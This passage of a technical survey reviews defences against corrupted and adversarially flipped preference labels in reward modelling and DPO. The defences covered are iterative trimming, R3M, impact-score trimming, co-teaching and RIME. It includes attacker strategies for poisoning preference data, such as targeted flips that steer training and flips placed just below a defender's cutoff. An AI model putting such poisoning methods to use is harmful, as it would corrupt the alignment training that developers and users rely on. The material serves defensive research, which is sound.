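For a fixed model, the best S contains the comparisons with the largest margins, and once S is fixed, finding the best model is ordinary training. Optimizing both at once is difficult. An exhaustive search would need a separate fit for each of the about 17 trillion ways to remove 10 comparisons from 100. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, note that the exact problem is hard in general, even for linear regression.

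### Alternating between fitting and trimming

Shen and Sanghavi approximate the solution by alternating between the two halves. For a reward model, their procedure would run as follows:

1. Train the model on all N comparisons.
2. Compute the loss of every comparison under the current model.
3. Keep the (1 − ε)N comparisons with the lowest losses.
4. Retrain the model on those comparisons only.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

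Step 2 ranks the full dataset in every round, so a comparison dropped in one round can return in the next. As with ROPO's filter, the procedure settles because no round can raise the trimmed loss, provided retraining finds the best fit each time.

The method works for neural networks because, as Shen and Sanghavi found, they are more accurate on correctly labelled examples than on mislabelled ones in the early epochs, though they can later memorise both. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Shen and Sanghavi therefore stopped training early in each of the first four rounds, then ran four more rounds with full training. When 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, this raised test accuracy from 62.0% to 81.0%. A network trained on only the correct labels reached 90.1%.

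On a small sample of MNIST with the same kind of error, trimming raised accuracy from 66.7% to 74.3% after one round and to 85.0% after five.

Systematic errors, which give all the mislabelled examples of one class the same wrong label, are the closest match to flipped comparisons in these experiments. Random errors among ten classes are spread over nine wrong labels and largely cancel, so ordinary training on MNIST still reached 80.9% accuracy when 70% of the labels were wrong at random. A comparison has only one possible wrong label, so a reward model trained with 70% flips would learn the reverse of the true preferences.

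### How a bad first fit persists

The first fit determines which comparisons are trimmed first. Suppose a reward model has one feature and one parameter θ, so that a comparison's margin is θ times the difference in that feature between the response labelled better and the other. Responses with more of the feature are truly better, so θ should be positive. In 80 of 100 comparisons, the label is correct and the difference is 1. In the other 20, an attacker has flipped the labels, which changes the difference from 5 to −5.

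At θ = 0, every comparison has a gradient weight of 0.5. The correct comparisons push θ up with a total gradient of 80 × 0.5 = 40, and the flips push it down with 20 × 5 × 0.5 = 50, so the first fit settles at about θ = −0.07. This gives the correct comparisons a margin of −0.07 and the flips a margin of +0.35. A developer who knows that ε is 0.2 and trims the 20 worst-fitting comparisons therefore removes only correct ones. The next fit moves θ further in the wrong direction, to −0.15, and the next trim again removes 20 correct comparisons. The procedure has converged, with a total trimmed loss of about 54. The exact trimmed estimator would remove the 20 flips instead, because that allows a loss close to zero, but the alternating procedure doesn't find this solution.

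A slightly weaker attack, with 16 flips against 84 correct comparisons, fails completely. At θ = 0 the upward force is 42 and the downward force is 40, so the first fit has the right sign. The flips therefore get the lowest margins, and the first trim removes all 16.

Shen and Sanghavi prove a related result for squared error on data that mix several linear relationships. The procedure approaches one of these relationships if its starting parameters are sufficiently closer to it than to the others. To avoid poor solutions, they restart the network from random parameters in every round. This can help a network that is stuck during training, but the restarted network still trains on the subset selected using the previous network. In the example above, a fresh fit to the same 80 comparisons would again give −0.15. The example also shows a weakness of ranking by loss, which ignores how far each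 comparison moves the parameters. Some later methods rank by that effect instead.

### Guarantees for linear rewards

Awasthi and colleagues identify conditions under which the alternating procedure always ends near the true parameters. They study generalized linear models, which include the Bradley–Terry model when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. An adversary may inspect the data and change any εN labels. For a Bradley–Terry model, their result implies that the estimated parameters are within a constant times ε·log(1/ε) of the true ones. This bound is nearly the best possible, because no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times ε. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% makes the bound about five times smaller.

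The proof first shows that the procedure stops only near a stationary point, which here means that moving the parameters towards the truth would barely raise the likelihood of the comparisons it keeps. It then shows that every such point lies close to the true parameters. The second step requires ε to be below a small constant and extreme feature differences to be rare, conditions that rule out the 20-flip example. The theorem also requires on the order of d/ε² comparisons for d features. Collecting more doesn't remove the remaining error, because the adversary's share of the data stays the same.

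Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, extend this to the policy. Their comparisons are between trajectories, which are sequences of H states and actions, and the adversary may alter both the labels and the recorded features of up to εN pairs. Both the rewards and the transitions between states must be linear in d known features. The method splits the data into three parts:

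- The first part provides an estimate of how the feature differences vary, made with a method that tolerates corrupted data.
- The second provides the reward estimate. After rescaling the features and filtering out abnormal ones, the method runs the alternating procedure from θ = 0.
- The third goes to an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, one that learns from recorded data without trying new actions. This algorithm must itself tolerate corrupted data.

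The rescaling and filtering are necessary because the alternating procedure protects only against wrong labels. The procedure starts from θ = 0, where every comparison has the same loss, so the first trim is arbitrary and the first fit is close to ordinary training.

The main guarantee also assumes uniform coverage: the compared trajectories must differ enough in every direction of the feature space. If ξ measures this variation, it must be at least 5ε. Otherwise the adversary could control most of the evidence about some part of the reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy's expected reward then falls short of the best possible by at most

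f(ε) + C·√(Hd)·(ε/ξ)·exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

where f(ε) is the error of the reinforcement learning step, C is a constant and L is the largest length of a trajectory's feature vector. In plain terms, the loss from a bad reward estimate grows almost in proportion to the share of corrupted comparisons, and it is larger when the data cover some features poorly.

The factor exp(2L) makes the bound far too loose for numerical forecasts. L can be as large as √H, so for trajectories of 25 steps the factor can reach exp(10), or about 22,000. The factor arises because the Bradley–Terry probability is almost flat when one trajectory is much better than the other, so labels on such pairs give little information about how much better it is.

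Uniform coverage is a strong assumption, and Mandal and colleagues also analyse two weaker ones. If the data need only cover the directions that matter for a good policy, the bound grows with ε^(1/4) when ε is small. Under a different coverage condition, it grows with √ε. Making the corruption rate 16 times smaller would reduce these bounds by factors of 2 and 4, compared with roughly 16 under uniform coverage. In both cases, the method keeps every reward model whose likelihood is close enough to that of the trimmed fit and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a large grid world and leave fine-tuning language models to future work.

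### Guessing the corruption rate

These methods take ε as an input, which in practice a developer has to guess. Mandal and colleagues use ε to set how many comparisons to trim, when to stop the alternation and, under the weaker assumptions, what range of reward models to keep.

As with ROPO's fixed 20%, a guess that is too low leaves flips in the training data, and one that is too high removes correct labels, and does so selectively. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer one of two responses, and 10% random flips reduce that share to 66% of the observed labels. The correct labels from the other 30% have negative margins, so the procedure removes them first. The table gives the preference probability the model learns after trimming.

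| Share trimmed | No flips | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.660 |
| 5% | 0.737 | 0.695 |
| 10% | 0.778 | 0.733 |
| 20% | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| 30% | 1.000 | 0.943 |

With 10% flips, trimming exactly 10% gives 0.733, which is only slightly closer to the true value of 0.7 than the 0.66 from ordinary training. The estimate is too high because most of the removed labels are honest. Of every 34 labels that favour the less popular response, 27 are honest minority votes and 7 are flips, so only about two of every ten removed labels are flips. Trimming 5% comes closest to 0.7, but this is because two errors happen to cancel. In a dataset with many kinds of comparison, the procedure first removes the labels that contradict the model's most confident predictions and keeps the labels on near-ties.

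Trimming therefore makes preferences look more one-sided than they are and inflates the score differences on which the policy depends.

In theory, it is better to trim too much than too little. Shen and Sanghavi prove that, for linear models with squared error, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error caused by ordinary noise. The proof requires the share of data kept to be smaller than the share that is clean. In their MNIST experiments, they trimmed 5, 10 or 15 percentage points more than the true share of wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

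| Wrong labels | No trimming | 5 points too much | 10 points too much | 15 points too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, systematic | 92.4 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 |
| 40%, systematic | 66.7 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 79.8 |
| 10%, random | 92.5 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| 70%, random | 80.9 | 84.5 | 80.4 | 68.0 |

With 40% systematic errors, trimming did much better than not trimming, even with the worst overestimate of the error rate. With only 10% wrong labels, trimming barely helped at best and lowered performance by about two points at worst. The largest drop came with 70% random errors, where overestimating the rate by 15 points left the network with 15% of an already small dataset. If the error rate in natural preference data is in the teens, as estimated, reward modeling is closer to the 10% case, where trimming helps little.

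Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing the share to trim by testing each setting on held-out data (cross-validation). As with the settings of a robust loss, this works when labels are flipped at random but not when an attacker has also altered the held-out labels.

### R3M: an offset for each comparison

Trimming either keeps a comparison at full strength or removes it. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a softer treatment called R3M (Robust Reward Modeling for RLHF). It gives each comparison its own offset δᵢ, so that the probability of the observed label becomes σ(mᵢ + δᵢ) and the offset can account for a surprising label without changing the reward model. Unrestricted offsets could account for every label and the reward model would learn nothing, so R3M adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each one. This L1 penalty tends to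 make most offsets exactly zero, which fits the assumption that wrong labels are sparse outliers.

For a comparison with margin m, the quantity to minimise is

log(1 + exp(−(m + δ))) + λ|δ|.

A negative offset would increase both terms, so the best offset is never negative. Raising a positive offset lowers the first term at the rate σ(−(m + δ)) and raises the second at the rate λ. The two rates are equal when m + δ = log((1 − λ)/λ), which gives the best offset as

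δ = max{log((1 − λ)/λ) − m, 0}.

The gradient weight of the comparison is now σ(−(m + δ)). If the offset is zero, this is the ordinary weight σ(−m). If the offset is positive, the weight is exactly λ. R3M therefore caps the gradient weight at λ:

weight = min{σ(−m), λ}.

With λ = 0.5, the cap takes effect at m = 0. A comparison with a margin of −3 gets an offset of 3, which lowers its weight from 0.953 to 0.5. Trimming would set the weight to 0. The table compares the two methods, with a trimming cutoff between 0 and −3.

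| Method | m = +3 | m = 0 | m = −3 | m = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| R3M, λ = 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Trimming | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

During training, Bukharin and colleagues compute the offset from this formula for each sampled comparison and then take an ordinary gradient step on the reward model. The offset adds negligible computation. The procedure amounts to training with a loss that follows the Bradley–Terry curve at high margins and becomes a straight line with slope −λ at low ones. The loss is unbounded because the line keeps rising as the margin falls.

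Unlike trimming, the straight line keeps the loss convex when the score is linear in its parameters, so every local minimum is a global one and a bad first fit cannot trap the training. It also leaves a hard comparison some influence, so the model can still learn from it, but a flip keeps the same influence. The cap limits a comparison's gradient weight but not the feature difference that multiplies it. In the earlier example with 80 correct comparisons and 20 flips, a flip still pulls five times as hard as a correct label with the same weight. R3M settles at θ = −0.08 with λ = 0.5 and at −0.49 with λ = 0.1, so a tighter cap makes the result worse.

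Like trimming, R3M exaggerates preferences. In the example where 70% of people prefer one response, λ = 0.5 gives a predicted probability of 0.786 without flips and 0.742 with 10% flips, almost the same as trimming 10%. The developer has to choose λ instead of guessing ε.

### What the consistency theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M recovers the true reward as the number of comparisons n grows, provided that the number of outliers s grows more slowly than n. The theorem assumes a finite set of prompts and responses, a separate score for each prompt–response pair, and bounded scores and true offsets. The mean squared error of the estimated score differences is then at most a constant times (4s + C₀K)/n, where K is the number of scores to estimate and C₀ is another constant. If s is no larger than K, the error shrinks at the same rate as with clean data.

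The condition on s is demanding. If s grows like the square root of n, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons may contain 100 outliers (1%), but a dataset of a million may contain only 1,000 (0.1%). If annotators make mistakes at a constant rate, s/n doesn't shrink, and the bound doesn't approach zero as the developer collects more data.

The theorem also doesn't show that the offsets help, because its penalty makes every estimated offset zero. The theorem sets λ = 1/n in an objective that averages the log losses over n comparisons but sums the penalties, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 per comparison in the formulas above. The gradient weight of the Bradley–Terry loss is always below 1, so a nonzero offset always adds more penalty than it removes loss. R3M therefore becomes ordinary maximum likelihood, and the theorem shows that ordinary training also tolerates a vanishing share of outliers.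 The experiments use penalties between 0.1 and 0.9 per comparison, which the theorem as stated doesn't cover.

### R3M under three kinds of corruption

The tests of explicit reward models used three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper. Small neural networks learned rewards from comparisons of short stretches of movement. The simulator's true reward determined the labels, and Bukharin and colleagues corrupted them in three ways:

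- Stochastic noise draws each label with probability σ(difference in true reward/τ), for τ between 1 and 3. Errors are most common when the two stretches are almost equally good.
- Myopic noise bases the label mainly on the last steps of each stretch, like an annotator who forgets the beginning.
- Irrational noise flips the clearest comparisons in each batch of 64, those with the largest difference in true reward. The three settings flip 4, 8 or 16 of them, which is 6.25%, 12.5% or 25%.

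For each kind of noise, the researchers checked which comparisons received a positive offset in one setting. In all three settings, wrong labels were much more common among these comparisons than among those with an offset of zero. This shows that wrong labels tend to have low margins, since a positive offset only means that the margin is below the cutoff. It doesn't show that R3M separates wrong labels from correct ones better than an ordinary reward model would, because the researchers didn't rank the comparisons by an ordinary model's margins.

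Bukharin and colleagues judged the reward models by the policies trained on them, not by their accuracy on held-out comparisons. R3M did better than the ordinary loss in 26 of the 27 combinations of robot, noise type and severity, though the ranges across random seeds often overlapped. Under stochastic noise, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the true reward divided by τ, so with enough data the ordinary loss would learn the right reward up to a scale factor. The cap therefore has no bias to correct there and must help in some other way, perhaps by limiting memorisation over several epochs.

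Irrational noise is the closest to a deliberate attack, and R3M offered little protection against severe irrational noise. With 25% of the labels flipped, policies trained on R3M's rewards earned 16% to 26% of the return of policies trained on the true reward, compared with 8% to 21% for the ordinary loss. This fits the one-feature example, in which a cap cannot compensate for flips on the comparisons with the largest differences.

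The tuning favoured R3M. Bukharin and colleagues tried nine values of λ in addition to the settings they tried for the ordinary loss, and chose the combination whose policy had the highest return. This gave R3M more chances to get a good result by luck. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 with no clear pattern across robots, and a developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose λ this way.

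Bukharin and colleagues also applied R3M to DPO with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, without adding flips. R3M gave positive offsets to 1.2% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF and 10.8% of those in a dataset of summaries. Claude 3 agreed less often with the labels of these comparisons than with the others, which suggests that some of these labels were wrong. But for a given model, a smaller λ raises the cutoff and gives more comparisons a positive offset, so the two percentages are not estimates of the error rate.

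The same DPO experiment included a filtering method that resembles one round of trimming. The method trained a model on all the data, removed the comparisons whose margins fell below a threshold, and trained a second model on the rest. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the win rate by 4.9 points on summaries but lowered it by 4.8 on dialogue, while R3M raised the win rate by more than 4 points on both.

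## Trimming by potential influence

Loss-based trimming and R3M both judge a label by how badly the current model fits it. Yang and colleagues instead propose removing the comparisons that would move the model most if someone had flipped their labels, whether or not anyone has. A developer can rank the comparisons this way before training, and an attacker who flips labels cannot change the ranking. Yang and colleagues designed the method for DPO with a simple kind of policy, but the same mathematics covers linear reward models.

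### The effect of one flip

A log-linear policy describes each response y to a prompt x by a fixed list of numbers, the feature vector ψ(x, y). It gives the response a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, y)), where θ holds the trainable weights. For a comparison, let v be the feature vector of the response labelled better minus that of the other. The DPO margin is then

m = β(θ · v − b),

where b is the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities under the starting model. Since θ appears only in θ · v, the gradient of the margin is βv for every θ.

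The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss is therefore −σ(−m)βv. A flip reverses the signs of both m and v, which turns the gradient into σ(m)βv. The difference between the two is

σ(m)βv + σ(−m)βv = βv,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) sum to 1. The shift is the same at the start of training, at the end and everywhere in between.

This identity comes from *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), which uses it to plan attacks and also proves it for explicit reward models. If the reward is φ · ψ(x, y), the margin is φ · v, and a flip shifts the gradient by exactly v. The factor β drops out because it belongs to the policy objective, not to the reward model's loss.

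The length of the shift, s = β‖v‖, is the comparison's impact score. Flipping the label turns v into −v, which has the same length, so the score doesn't depend on whether the label is right. In the earlier one-feature example, where loss-based trimming removed only correct comparisons, trimming by impact score removes exactly the 20 flipped comparisons, because they have the largest feature differences. It would remove the same 20 if their labels were correct.

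### Hard and soft trimming

Trim-K needs an upper limit K on the number of flips. It ranks the N comparisons by impact score, discards the K highest and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. The selection stays fixed throughout training, unlike in the alternating procedure.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives the one at rank r, for r up to K, a weight of

exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ).

All lower-ranked comparisons keep a weight of 1. A very small τ reproduces Trim-K, and a very large one reproduces ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues set K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000 in their main experiment. The top-ranked comparison then has a weight of 0.09, the one at rank 24,000 has 0.30, and the weight approaches 1 at the cutoff. The average weight of the top 48,000 is about 0.38.

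Both rules lose useful data. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) uses Fisher information to measure how much a comparison reveals about the weights of a linear Bradley–Terry reward model. This information is vvᵀp(1 − p), where v is the feature difference and p is the probability of the preference. At the same p, doubling the feature difference quadruples the information. The comparisons that an attacker would most like to flip therefore include many of the most informative ones, except where the outcome is so predictable that p(1 − p) is close to zero.

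### Two sources of error

Yang and colleagues compare the gradient that the defender follows with the gradient of ordinary DPO on the full, unflipped data. The gap has two parts. One is the bias from removing clean comparisons, which would exist even without an attack, and the other is the effect of the flips that survive trimming. Let s₍ⱼ₎ be the j-th highest score and δ = s₍K+1₎ the highest score that remains after trimming. For Trim-K, the limits are:

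- Bias from removing clean data: at most [Kδ + s₍₁₎ + … + s₍K₎]/N.
- Effect of surviving flips: at most Kδ/(N − K).

The sum of the removed scores largely determines the bias. The limit on the surviving flips' effect depends on the scores only through the cutoff δ, because at most K flips remain and each can shift the summed gradient by at most δ. For Soft-Trim-K, the limit on the bias depends on the top K scores, each multiplied by the weight its comparison lost. The limit on the attack depends on the K largest products of weight and score, divided by the total weight.

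These limits hold for every choice of up to K flips, including one by an attacker who knows the defence, but they don't show that trimming helps. Without a defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most [s₍₁₎ + … + s₍K₎]/N, and that sum already appears in Trim-K's limit on the bias. If all scores equalled s and K were 30% of N, the combined limit would be 1.03s for Trim-K and 0.3s for ordinary DPO. Trimming can have the better guarantee only when the actual bias is far below its limit, for instance because the removed comparisons pull in nearly the same average direction as the rest. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

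Dividing the gradient error by the curvature μ of the loss gives an upper bound on the distance between the two sets of trained parameters. This requires training to stay within a distance R of the starting parameters, because the logistic loss flattens out further away. The KL divergence between the two policies is then at most half the squared distance. For a policy with 384 independent features and β = 1, as in the main experiment, μ cannot exceed about 0.0026. With a gradient error of 0.1, the upper bound would therefore be at least 38 for the distance and more than 700 for the divergence, whereas no divergence in the experiment exceeded 1.1.

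A quadratic penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_ref‖², keeps the parameters close to their starting point θ_ref. It raises the curvature to μ + λ but can increase the bias by as much as λR.

### The Stanford Human Preferences experiment

Yang and colleagues took 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public dataset derived from Reddit, and flipped 48,000 (30%) of them. A small, frozen text encoder turned each prompt and response into 384 features, and training changed only the 384 weights in θ. The starting model was log-linear too, so the DPO margin reduces to β(θ − θ_ref) · v. Training was therefore equivalent to fitting a linear reward model with weights β(θ − θ_ref), and the resulting policy is the exact optimum for that reward under the KL penalty. The results carry over to an explicit reward model with frozen features if reinforcement learning finds this optimum.

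The test gave each policy 5,000 held-out prompts with 100 candidate responses each, and measured its KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learned from the unflipped data. Zero means that the two policies match on these prompts despite the flips and the defence, but the measure doesn't show whether either policy prefers good responses. The penalised versions used λ = 0.001.

| Training | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
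|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Unbiased loss, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

The top-impact attack flips the 48,000 comparisons with the highest impact scores. Trim-K with K = 48,000 removes exactly these comparisons, so this attack is the best possible case for the method. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes entirely from the lost data, since Trim-K produces the same divergence on clean data. Soft trimming produces a divergence of only 0.007 on clean data, but it leaves more of the attack in place because the flipped comparisons keep part of their weight.

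An attacker who knew the cutoff could instead flip the 48,000 comparisons just below it. Trim-K would then discard 48,000 correct comparisons and keep all the flipped ones, raising the corruption rate from 30% to 43%. None of the attacks in the experiment did this.

Under random flips, about 30% of the trimmed comparisons are corrupted, the same share as in the whole dataset. Trimming therefore leaves the corruption rate unchanged, and its gain of 0.002 is smaller than Trim-K's standard deviation of 0.003 across ten random draws. The unbiased loss, given the true flip rate, did far better than trimming under random flips, but against the targeted attack it was nearly four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO, because its correction assumes random flips.

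The targeted attack chooses flips whose combined gradient shifts steer training towards a particular θ, here the reflection of the clean solution through the starting point. Trim-K removed 42% of these flips, which lowered the corruption rate from 30% to 25%, but the policy ended up further from the clean one than without trimming. The remaining flips still push training in a coordinated direction, and trimming also removed nearly 28,000 correct comparisons with high scores, many of which probably pushed the other way.

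With the quadratic penalty, trimming did help against the targeted attack. Trim-K lowered the divergence from 0.1296 to 0.1176 and Soft-Trim-K lowered it to 0.1232, reductions of 9.3% and 4.9%. But the penalty alone had already lowered it from 0.289 to 0.1296, about 93% of the total improvement with Trim-K. The penalty also has a drawback, since penalised DPO on clean data ends up 0.069 away from the ordinary policy. WDPO and KLDPO, two existing methods designed for shifts in the data distribution, did better than either trimming rule against this attack, with divergences of 0.103 and 0.107. On clean data, their divergences were 0.096 and 0.089, higher than that of penalised DPO.

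To check whether the impact score matters, the researchers also removed the same number of comparisons at random, using the penalty in every case. Trimming by impact score came closer to the clean policy than random removal under both attacks, by 0.028 for top-impact and 0.009 for targeted. Random removal was better by 0.009 on clean data and by 0.004 under random flips. This agrees with the information argument that losing high-impact comparisons is harmful unless an attacker has concentrated on them.

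### Smaller attacks and wrong guesses of K

Yang and colleagues also repeated the targeted attack at lower rates on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, with 6,000 training pairs from each. The divergences below are averages over three random seeds. They cover only the two responses in each held-out pair, so they aren't comparable with the previous table.

| Dataset | Flips | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
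|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% flips, the penalised defences at least doubled the divergence, so they did more harm than the attack. At 10%, they roughly matched ordinary DPO on SHP and were still worse on the other two datasets. From 20% upwards, they beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets, but trimming never improved on the penalty alone by more than 0.004. Without the penalty, Trim-K was no better than ordinary DPO at any flip rate on any dataset.

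Another experiment fixed the attack at 20% and varied the defender's K from 0 to 32% of the data. The guarantee requires K to be at least the true number of flips, but results with the penalty hardly depended on K. On SHP, the divergence fell from 0.0390 without trimming to 0.0357 at the largest K, compared with 0.0743 for ordinary DPO. The method looks insensitive to a wrong K mainly because trimming contributes little. Without the penalty, a larger K generally made the results worse, and on HH-RLHF the divergence rose from 0.0818 to 0.1099.

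The researchers also chose the K that gave the closest match to the clean policy on held-out pairs, which a real defender couldn't do. For Trim-K without the penalty, the best K was zero in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, it was 32% in eight of nine. Neither is close to the 20% of labels that were actually wrong, so the best K is a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

### Reward models whose features change

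In a neural reward model, a flip shifts the gradient by ∇r(x, y) − ∇r(x, y′), where y is the response labelled better and y′ is the other. The formula is still exact, but these gradients depend on the current parameters. A trimming rule fixed at the start may therefore keep a comparison whose score is low then but becomes high later. The loss is also not convex, so a small gradient error no longer guarantees a small parameter distance.

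Yang and colleagues ran a preliminary test with a small nonlinear DPO policy, computing the impact scores once, before training. The policy had one hidden layer of eight units on top of 32 frozen features, for a total of 272 trainable parameters. Trimming again helped only in combination with the penalty. Under a 30% targeted attack, the divergence without the penalty was 0.213 for ordinary DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. With the penalty, it was 0.141 for DPO, 0.115 for Trim-K and 0.128 for Soft-Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for penalised Trim-K to 0.106.

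These features were frozen, whereas developers usually train most or all of a reward model's network. Nobody knows how quickly the impact ranking would then change. Scores from the start of training may be a poor guide, because an explicit reward model begins with a new scoring layer, and the gradients for the rest of the network pass through that layer's arbitrary initial weights. Recomputing the scores later would address this but would give up one of the method's main advantages, because flipped labels would by then have helped to shape the network's features, and therefore the scores that decide which comparisons to remove.

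Even with a frozen encoder, the score reflects only differences that the features capture. In the SHP experiment, 35,256 of the 160,000 training pairs had an impact score of zero. The encoder read at most 256 tokens of each prompt and response together, so a long prompt probably left no room for the response and made the two feature vectors identical. Flipping such a pair has no effect on this policy but could greatly affect a reward model that reads the whole text.

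Other researchers have applied gradient-based scores to full language models using influence functions. These estimate how the loss on a validation set would change if a labelled comparison were given more weight. Unlike the impact score, this estimate depends on the label and needs validation data that the developer trusts. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used it with an 8-billion-parameter reward model to find labels they had flipped in favour of longer or more flattering answers. The estimate identified these labels more reliably than GPT-4o did.

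Finding bad labels doesn't guarantee a better model. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the most harmful 10% of about 8,500 summary comparisons and retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on their 1,000 test pairs. They didn't flip any labels themselves, so the result doesn't show how well such pruning would work against an attack.

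## Small-loss selection and co-teaching

Small-loss selection trains a reward model only on the comparisons that the current model fits best, assuming that their labels are correct. For a given model, it ranks comparisons exactly as trimming by loss does, and differs mainly in timing. Iterative trimming fits a model and then ranks the whole dataset, whereas small-loss selection usually works batch by batch during ordinary training, before the model can memorise flipped labels. Many versions also use a second model to select the comparisons, which keeps a model from reinforcing its own errors.

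### Why a small loss suggests a correct label

The assumption behind small-loss selection comes from experiments with image classifiers. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random images or labels, error rates varied much less between examples. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share and memorise the exceptions later. A randomly flipped label is usually an exception, so its loss should stay high for a while.

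But the examples the network kept getting wrong were real, and most presumably had correct labels. Comparisons with a high early loss are therefore those that don't fit the common pattern, which include hard comparisons as well as ones with flipped labels.

Networks can also learn wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained on arithmetic tasks did so, and the gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. A small network trained on MNIST showed a similar order. Each update used the full dataset, whereas developers train reward models on small batches, so the result may not carry over. It does show that the order of learning depends on the training procedure.

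In reward models, the loss becomes less informative as training goes on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two preference datasets. By the end of training, the models fitted most of the comparisons they had trained on, so a filter applied only then would have smaller differences in loss to use.

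### Co-teaching

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built the assumption into a training method for image classifiers with two networks:

1. Start the two networks from different random weights.
2. Give both networks the same batch and compute each network's loss on every example.
3. For each network, select a fraction R of the batch with the lowest losses.
4. Update each network on the examples selected with the other network's losses.
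5. Repeat with new batches, lowering R over the first ten epochs.

In epoch T, each network trains on a fraction R = 1 − ε·min(T/10, 1) of each batch. With 45% wrong labels (ε = 0.45) and batches of 128, that is about 99 examples per batch in the fifth epoch and 70 from the tenth onwards. The first epochs use nearly the whole batch because the networks have not yet started to memorise wrong labels.

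The exchange is meant to prevent errors from building up. If a network selects its own data, it keeps any wrong labels it has already fitted, and training on them lowers their loss further. A network with different starting weights may reject those labels because it has fitted different ones. Han and colleagues offer this as an intuition and leave a theoretical guarantee to future work.

The table compares the test accuracy, in per cent, of co-teaching and of a single network that selects its own low-loss examples. The rows marked "one class" have systematic errors, the kind closest to flipped comparisons. The remaining rows have errors spread over all the other classes.

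| Dataset and wrong labels | Ordinary training | One network selecting for itself | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 45%, one class | 56.5 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| MNIST, 50%, spread | 66.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 45%, one class | 49.5 | 58.1 | 72.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 50%, spread | 48.9 | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20%, spread | 76.3 | 80.8 | 82.3 |

On CIFAR-10 with 50% wrong labels spread across the classes, selection by a single network added 22 points of accuracy, and having two networks select examples for each other added only 3 more. When each class's wrong labels all named the same other class, single-network selection added 9 points and the second network another 14. If this pattern carries over to comparisons, a second model should be valuable.

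These experiments used the true error rate to set R. On MNIST with 45% one-class errors, accuracy was 87.6% when the filter dropped 45% of examples, 97.9% when it dropped 1.25 times as many, and 69.5% when it dropped 1.5 times as many. Dropping slightly more than the error rate helps because the ranking is imperfect, so a filter that drops exactly 45% keeps some wrong labels.

### RIME

In robot control, the reward model and the policy often train at the same time. The policy produces new movements, a teacher compares short segments of them, and the reward model's updated scores then change the policy. A correct label can therefore have a high loss because the movement is new to the reward model. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a filter for this setting, with one threshold for trusting labels and another for reversing them.

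Both thresholds apply to the KL divergence between the label and the model's prediction. When the label names a single winner, this divergence equals the Bradley–Terry loss. RIME trusts a comparison if its loss is below

τ_lower = −ln ρ + αρ + βs.

Here ρ is the largest loss among the trusted comparisons in RIME's last update, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. Cheng and colleagues set α to 0.5 and lower β from 3 to 1 during training. The last term loosens the filter when losses vary widely, as they may when the policy starts to behave in new ways.

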